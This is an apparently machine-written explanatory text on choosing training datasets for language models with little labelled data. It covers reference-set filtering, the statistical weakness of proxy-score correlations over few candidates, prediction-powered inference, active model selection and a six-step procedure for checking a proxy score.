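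In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) found that filtering can help without making the data more like the reference set. They trained models on text selected by increasingly strict filters, then measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and how well it predicted the reference text. Stricter filters generally improved accuracy. But with two reference sets, OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, models trained with the strictest filters predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

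This happens because the classifier's score depends on a ratio. An ideal classifier ranks a document by how common that kind of document is in the reference set divided by how common it is in the web text. Suppose news articles make up 30% of the reference set and 20% of the web text, while worked exercises make up 5% and 1%. The ratio is 1.5 for news and 5 for exercises. A strict filter therefore keeps the exercises and discards the news, even though news is six times as common in the reference set. In these experiments, the documents with high ratios happened to be more useful for the science questions.

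The results depended on the reference set. When it was a collection of mathematical web pages, the strictest filter reduced accuracy, perhaps because the text it kept was too specialised. Stricter filtering improved both accuracy and the model's prediction of the reference text when the ARC-Easy questions were the reference set. The second result is encouraging for a team whose reference sample consists of real questions from its own task.

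Some of the benchmark gains from filtering may not carry over to real tasks. In *Gaperon (2025)*, researchers hid 35 benchmark documents among almost 100,000 web pages and ranked them all with four quality classifiers. They argue that one widely used classifier would increase the share of leaked test questions in the training data. A model trained on that data could score higher just because it had seen the questions.

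With enough computing power, filtering may not be necessary. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared a sample of unfiltered web text with five filtered versions of it. Filtering helped small models, but larger models trained for long enough predicted other text best when trained on the unfiltered sample. Adding documents with their words in random order could improve these larger models further. Mohri and colleagues note that false text that looks just like good text could still do harm, and a filter based on resemblance would keep it. They trained models from scratch, so the results may not apply to fine-tuning on a synthetic dataset.

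### A biased reference sample

Gao's filter discarded books and medical abstracts because the reference set contained little text like them. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models (2024)* makes the broader point that a reference set is unlikely to include every kind of good data. Some filters therefore keep a few low-scoring documents at random. Gao's filter did this too, but it still discarded much of the book-like and medical text when it was set to be strict.

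A reference sample of real inputs can also be biased. Suppose half of all staff questions are about sales and half about maintenance, but the team collects its sample from an office where 90% are about sales. Candidate A has the same mix as that office, and candidate B is split evenly between the two topics.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions about sales | 90% | 50% |
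| Accuracy on sales questions | 80% | 75% |
| Accuracy on maintenance questions | 40% | 70% |
| Accuracy on the reference sample | 76% | 74.5% |
| Accuracy on all staff questions | 60% | 72.5% |

A distance score would favour A because A matches the reference sample exactly. A test with correct answers for every question in the sample would also favour A, even though B is much better for the staff as a whole. Collecting more questions from the same office wouldn't help. The team would need questions from other offices, or at least a reliable estimate of how common each kind of question is, so that it could give the maintenance questions more weight.

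## How much evidence a choice needs

A team without labels can't check how well a proxy score ranks its own candidates. It has to rely on correlations that other people measured on other tasks, usually on 5 to 32 candidates. With so few, a useless score can show a high correlation by chance.

### How large a correlation has to be

A correlation is *statistically significant* at the 5% level if a score unrelated to performance would produce one at least as large, in either direction, no more than 5% of the time. For K candidates, the smallest significant Pearson correlation is

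r = t / √(t² + K − 2),

where t is the cut-off from Student's t distribution with K − 2 degrees of freedom.

| Candidates | Correlation needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | RingSQL datasets |
| 8 | 0.71 | SynQuE text-to-SQL; DataPrep-Bench medicine, finance and law |
| 10 | 0.63 | DataPrep-Bench mathematics |
| 14 | 0.53 | DataPrep-Bench general text |
| 32 | 0.35 | SynQuE sentiment |

For Spearman correlation with five candidates, only a perfect or perfectly reversed order is significant.

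Many published correlations fall short of these cut-offs. Chen and Zhong report 18 Pearson correlations for text-to-SQL, from six scores on three databases, and only three exceed 0.71. For sentiment, all four embedding scores pass easily, but neither version of LENS passes. For images, with six candidates per test, the cut-off is 0.81, and no score reaches it. These comparisons are rough because each published figure is an average over five reference samples.

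A confidence interval shows the uncertainty more clearly. The usual method converts r to z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(K − 3) for K candidates. For r = 0.70 and eight candidates, z is 0.87 and its standard error is 0.45, so the 95% interval for z runs from −0.01 to 1.74. Converting back gives an interval for the correlation of −0.01 to 0.94. With 32 candidates, the interval for the same r would be 0.46 to 0.84.

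Several tests together give better evidence than one. MMD's Pearson correlations for the three text-to-SQL databases were 0.85, 0.79 and 0.46. If these are independent tests of one underlying correlation, averaging the z values gives an estimate of 0.74, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.90. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the same language models and kinds of prompt produced the candidates for all three databases. Training three base models on the same eight datasets, as Liang and colleagues did, adds even less evidence, because the datasets and their scores stay the same.

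### From a correlation to an expected gain

If scores and accuracies both follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, a score with correlation r puts a random pair of candidates in the right order with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π. For r = 0.70 this is 75%. Picking the top candidate gains, on average,

r × σ × c

over the average candidate, where σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true accuracies and c is the number of standard deviations by which the best of K candidates typically exceeds the average. For five candidates, c is 1.16.

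The RingSQL datasets have a standard deviation of about 2 points. With that spread, choosing by a score with a correlation of 0.70 would gain about 1.6 points, compared with 2.3 for a perfectly correlated one. If the team knows only that the correlation lies between −0.01 and 0.94, the expected gain could be anywhere from zero to 2.2 points.

### Picking the best of many scores

Testing many scores and reporting the best makes chance results more likely. If 18 useless scores were independent, the probability that at least one would be significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or 60%. With eight candidates, the strongest of the 18 correlations would exceed about 0.73 in absolute value half the time.

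Of the 324 correlations that Liang and colleagues report, about 16 would be significant even if every score were useless. One that looks like luck comes from Task2Vec, which summarises a dataset as a single vector. In law, its correlation had a size of 0.91 for Mistral but only 0.12 for each of the other two models. A useless score would reach 0.91 about once in 600 tries, so one such result among 324 isn't very surprising.

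A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of scores. For 18 scores and eight candidates, this raises the correlation needed from 0.71 to about 0.89. DAS's correlations in medicine range from 0.72 to 0.87, so none would pass. In mathematics, the corrected cut-off for ten candidates is about 0.83, and DAS's correlations of 0.93 and 0.94 for two of the base models would pass. The correction is unnecessary for a score that someone chose before seeing any results. A more convincing check is to choose the score using one group of tasks and measure its correlation on another.

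### When easy comparisons raise the correlation

DataPrep-Bench mixes subjects, which could raise a score's correlation even if the score couldn't rank the relevant datasets. A score can have a significant correlation overall and still rank the relevant datasets in reverse order, as in this invented example with three text-to-SQL datasets and three for other tasks.

| Candidate | Topic | Similarity to real questions | Accuracy after training |
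|---|---|---|---|
| A | Text-to-SQL | 0.90 | 60% |
| B | Text-to-SQL | 0.85 | 63% |
| C | Text-to-SQL | 0.80 | 66% |
| D | Medical advice | 0.40 | 32% |
| E | Travel | 0.35 | 30% |
| F | Poetry | 0.30 | 31% |

The Pearson correlation over all six candidate datasets is 0.97, well above the 0.81 needed for significance, but among the text-to-SQL datasets it is −1. Dataset A, which has the highest score, beats the average of all six by 13 points but is 3 points below the average of the three datasets that a text-to-SQL team would consider.

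Researchers who evaluate automatic scores for translation and other language tasks have repeatedly found that outlying systems can inflate the scores' correlation with human ratings. In *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020), which took repeated samples of ten English–German translation systems, every score had a correlation above 0.97 whenever the sample included the most extreme outlier. The paper also tested BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. For English–Kazakh, removing outliers cut BLEU's correlation from 0.85 to 0.58. In *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (2024), treating the uncorrected text as one more system raised most scores' correlations so much that the scores became hard to compare.

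*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that a metric can achieve a high correlation across systems that differ widely in quality by ordering the easy pairs correctly, but in practice people use metrics to compare similar systems. A team using a proxy benchmark should therefore look for its correlation with real-task performance among candidates as similar as the team's own.

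Noise in the measured accuracies can instead make a good score look worse. With the app-store database's 60 test questions, an accuracy of 30% has a standard error of about 6 points. If the candidates' true accuracies also had a standard deviation of 6 points, half the variance in the measured accuracies would be noise, and even a perfect score would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with them. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) adds that the noise can also match a score's errors by chance, giving a high correlation that a second experiment wouldn't reproduce.

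### How many real inputs a score needs

Chen and Zhong repeated their text-to-SQL experiment with reference samples of different sizes. The table gives the average Spearman correlation over the three databases.

| Score | 25 real questions | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAD | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| MMD | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| MAUVE | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| LENS, 32B | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| MDM (uses no real questions) | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

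With 25 questions, MDM was the best score even though it ignores them. With 50, it was the worst.

The effect of adding questions varied widely between databases, which the averages don't show. About 70% of PAD's improvement between 25 and 50 questions came from the app-store database. On the other two databases, PAD's average rose only from 0.35 to 0.54. With more questions, MAUVE improved from −0.14 to 0.81 on the movie database but fell from 0.65 to 0.32 on the app-store one.

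The experiment may also overstate the value of a larger sample. Chen and Zhong drew the reference sample from the same questions they used to test the models, but a company's future questions won't already be in its sample. A 50-question sample contained most of the test set for two databases, including 50 of the 60 app-store questions.

A team has only one reference sample, so the variation between samples matters as much as the average. On the app-store database with 30 questions, PAD's Spearman correlation had a standard deviation of 0.36 across five random samples, compared with 0.05 for MMD. The 32B version of LENS varied by about 0.22 on each database, though Chen and Zhong also gave it a new rubric for each sample.

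Embedding scores needed fewer inputs than LENS on sentiment. When the number of real tweets increased from 100 to 200, MMD's correlation barely changed, from 0.44 to 0.45, while PAD's rose from 0.47 to 0.53 and LENS's from −0.13 to 0.38. There is no single safe number of inputs, but 25 to 30 seem too few to rely on PAD or LENS alone.

### What a few labels can do

Once a team has trained its candidates, labels measure what it wants to know directly. For a model with accuracy p on n labelled questions, the 95% margin of error is about

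1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

Near 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 18 points either way with 30 labels, 10 points with 100, and 5 points with 400.

To compare two models, a team should test both on the same questions and analyse the difference question by question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) both recommend this *paired* comparison wherever it is practical. Pairing reduces the margin of error if the models tend to do well or badly on the same questions, because the shared difficulty cancels out.

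Suppose model A is right on 55% of questions and model B on 50%. Both are right on 45%, only A is right on 10%, and only B is right on 5%. In a paired comparison, where both models answer the same 100 questions, the margin of error on the 5-point difference is 7.5 points. If each model answered a different set of 100 questions, the margin would be 13.8 points, and reducing it to 7.5 would take more than three times as many questions per model.

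Pairing can also save labels. If two text-to-SQL models return the same result for a question, they are either both right or both wrong, so the question adds nothing to the difference between them. The team only has to label the questions on which the results differ. If the results differ on 100 of 400 questions, labelling those 100 gives the same comparison as labelling all 400.

The team can limit the number of training runs by using proxy scores to cut a long list of datasets to two or three. It can then train models on those and label questions to choose between them.

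Small labelled samples become less reliable as the number of candidates grows. If 100 models all had a true accuracy of 50% and made independent errors, the top scorer would get about 73% on 30 labelled questions. A team that has used its labels to pick a winner therefore needs new labels to estimate the winner's accuracy.

### Combining a few labels with many automatic ones

*Prediction-powered inference* combines a small number of human labels with a large number of automatic ones, such as an AI judge's verdicts. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, adapt it to comparing two systems. For each question, let y be the human score for system A minus the human score for system B, and let f be the same difference according to the automatic score. The estimated difference between the systems is

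λ × (average f on unlabelled questions) + (average of y − λf on labelled questions),

where λ controls how much the automatic score counts.

For example, suppose a judge marks both models' answers to 1,000 unlabelled questions and puts A ahead by 8 points. On 100 other questions, labelled by human experts, the judge puts A ahead by 7 points but the experts put it ahead by only 3. The judge therefore overstates A's lead by about 4 points. With λ = 1, the formula subtracts that amount: 8 + (3 − 7) = 4 points. Lee and colleagues have a similar aim when they correct a judge using its error rates.

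With the best choice of λ, the reduction in variance compared with using human labels alone is

ρ² × U / (L + U),

where ρ is the correlation between y and f across questions, L is the number of labelled questions and U is the number of unlabelled ones. If ρ is 0.6 and unlabelled questions are plentiful, the variance falls by 36%, so 64 labels do the work of 100. If ρ is 0.3, the saving is only 9%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same rule of thumb for estimating a single average.

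The company in the text-to-SQL example would gain less, because it has only a few dozen questions. With 30 labelled and 30 unlabelled questions, a ρ of 0.6 reduces the variance by 18%.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on six collections of machine translations, using human ratings for 20 to 200 inputs and automatic scores for 800 more. When the automatic scores came from GEMBA, which uses a language model, intervals based on them alone were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time, instead of 95%. Intervals that combined human ratings and automatic scores contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings alone.

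The benefit depends on how good the automatic scores are. In a simulation with 200 labels in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the average interval length was 1.15 with labels alone, 0.45 with an ideal predictor and 1.22 with a poor one. Choosing λ well prevents most of the harm from a poor predictor, because λ can shrink towards zero. When the predictor was fitted without correcting for the fitting, the interval length was 0.43, but the interval contained the true value only 87% of the time.

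In simulations by Gao and colleagues, when there were few labels, the standard test too often found differences that didn't exist. A permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences, made this error less often but was more likely to miss real differences. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* found that its formulas became noticeably less accurate with fewer than 20 labels.

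Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can be biased if the labelled questions don't resemble the unlabelled ones, so a team should choose at random which questions to label. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a practical guide, includes a separate step for checking assumptions before choosing a version of the method.

### Choosing which items to label

*Active model selection* tries to find the best model with fewer labels by choosing the most informative items to label. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) proposes CODA, a method for classifiers. CODA uses agreement and disagreement among the candidates to decide which item to label next, then updates the probability that each candidate is the best. On the paper's 26 benchmark tasks, it reduced the number of labels needed by as much as 70% or more compared with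 the previous best method. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2026) applies the idea to models that write free text, using similarity between responses instead of agreement on the class.

A more recent test gives less reason for optimism. In *AgentSSL*, Lin, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write programs that train image classifiers from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. They compared two ways of using a fixed number of labels. One used all the labels for training and chose a program with a label-free score. The other used half for training and half to choose the program.

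Using half the labels for selection raised accuracy by 19 to 26 points on photographs of diabetic eye disease, where the label-free score failed. The size of the gain depended on how the researchers chose which images to label. On four of the other five datasets, using half the labels for selection lowered accuracy however they chose the images. Averaged over the six datasets, labelling random images gained 3.6 points, the best active method gained 4.2, and CODA, which lost 29 points on one dataset, gained 0.2. Random labelling is therefore a sensible default, and it also suits prediction-powered inference.

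Lin and colleagues also found that using a label-free score to pick among human-designed methods led to choices 1.7 to 42.7 points less accurate than the best method available. The largest gap, 47.3 points, came from choosing an agent's program by its accuracy on a small labelled set, so having some labels doesn't guarantee a good choice.

### A procedure for checking a proxy

Before relying on a ranking, a team can test whether the score behind it works as expected on the team's own data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method for measuring changes in models' output, whose checks included comparisons that should show no difference, comparisons with a known difference, and limits fixed in advance for what counts as equivalent. A similar procedure for proxy scores has six steps.

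1. Write down the scores, encoders and settings to use, and how large a gap counts as a tie, before seeing any rankings.
2. Rank the candidates by simple baselines, such as dataset size, average question length and vocabulary diversity. If question length alone gives the same order as MMD, the MMD ranking may reflect nothing more than length.
3. Split one candidate at random into two halves and score each half. The gap between them shows how large a difference chance can produce.
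4. Plant some bad candidates. One could contain questions about an unrelated database, another a single realistic question repeated 1,000 times, and a third a good dataset with its queries shuffled among the questions. A useful score should rank the first two near the bottom. Scores that use only questions can't detect the third, so it tests the team's separate checks on the queries.
5. Resample the real questions many times and count how often each candidate comes first. For a domain classifier, use random subsets without repeats, because copies of one question could otherwise end up in both the training and test data. If one person asked several similar questions, keep them together when resampling.
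6. Repeat the ranking with at least one other encoder and one other kind of score.

The settings used to compute a measure can greatly affect how well it predicts real results. On sentiment tasks, PAD's Spearman correlation with real results was 0.64 with a random forest as the domain classifier, 0.53 with logistic regression and 0.43 with a small neural network. If versions of the measure with different settings rank the options differently, the choice depends on an arbitrary setting. Agreement doesn't prove that the ranking is right, since the versions may share the same flaw.

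The team should label questions instead of relying on the scores if a planted bad candidate ranks well, if different encoders put different candidates first, or if the leading candidate comes first in fewer than, say, 90% of resamples. The 90% threshold is a judgement and should be higher when a bad choice would be expensive. Labelling is also worthwhile whenever it costs less than the likely loss from a wrong choice.

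For a paired comparison, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference d is roughly

n = 7.85 × q / d²,

where q is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. If q is 15%, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 120 questions, a 5-point difference about 470, and a 2-point difference about 2,900. Only the questions with different results need labels, but a company with 40 real questions can still detect only very large differences.

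If the leading candidates are too close to tell apart, the choice between them matters less than whether to train at all. The team should use its first labels to compare the leading candidate with the model before training. The worst RingSQL dataset lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by 7.1 points, and detecting a loss of that size would take about 230 questions.
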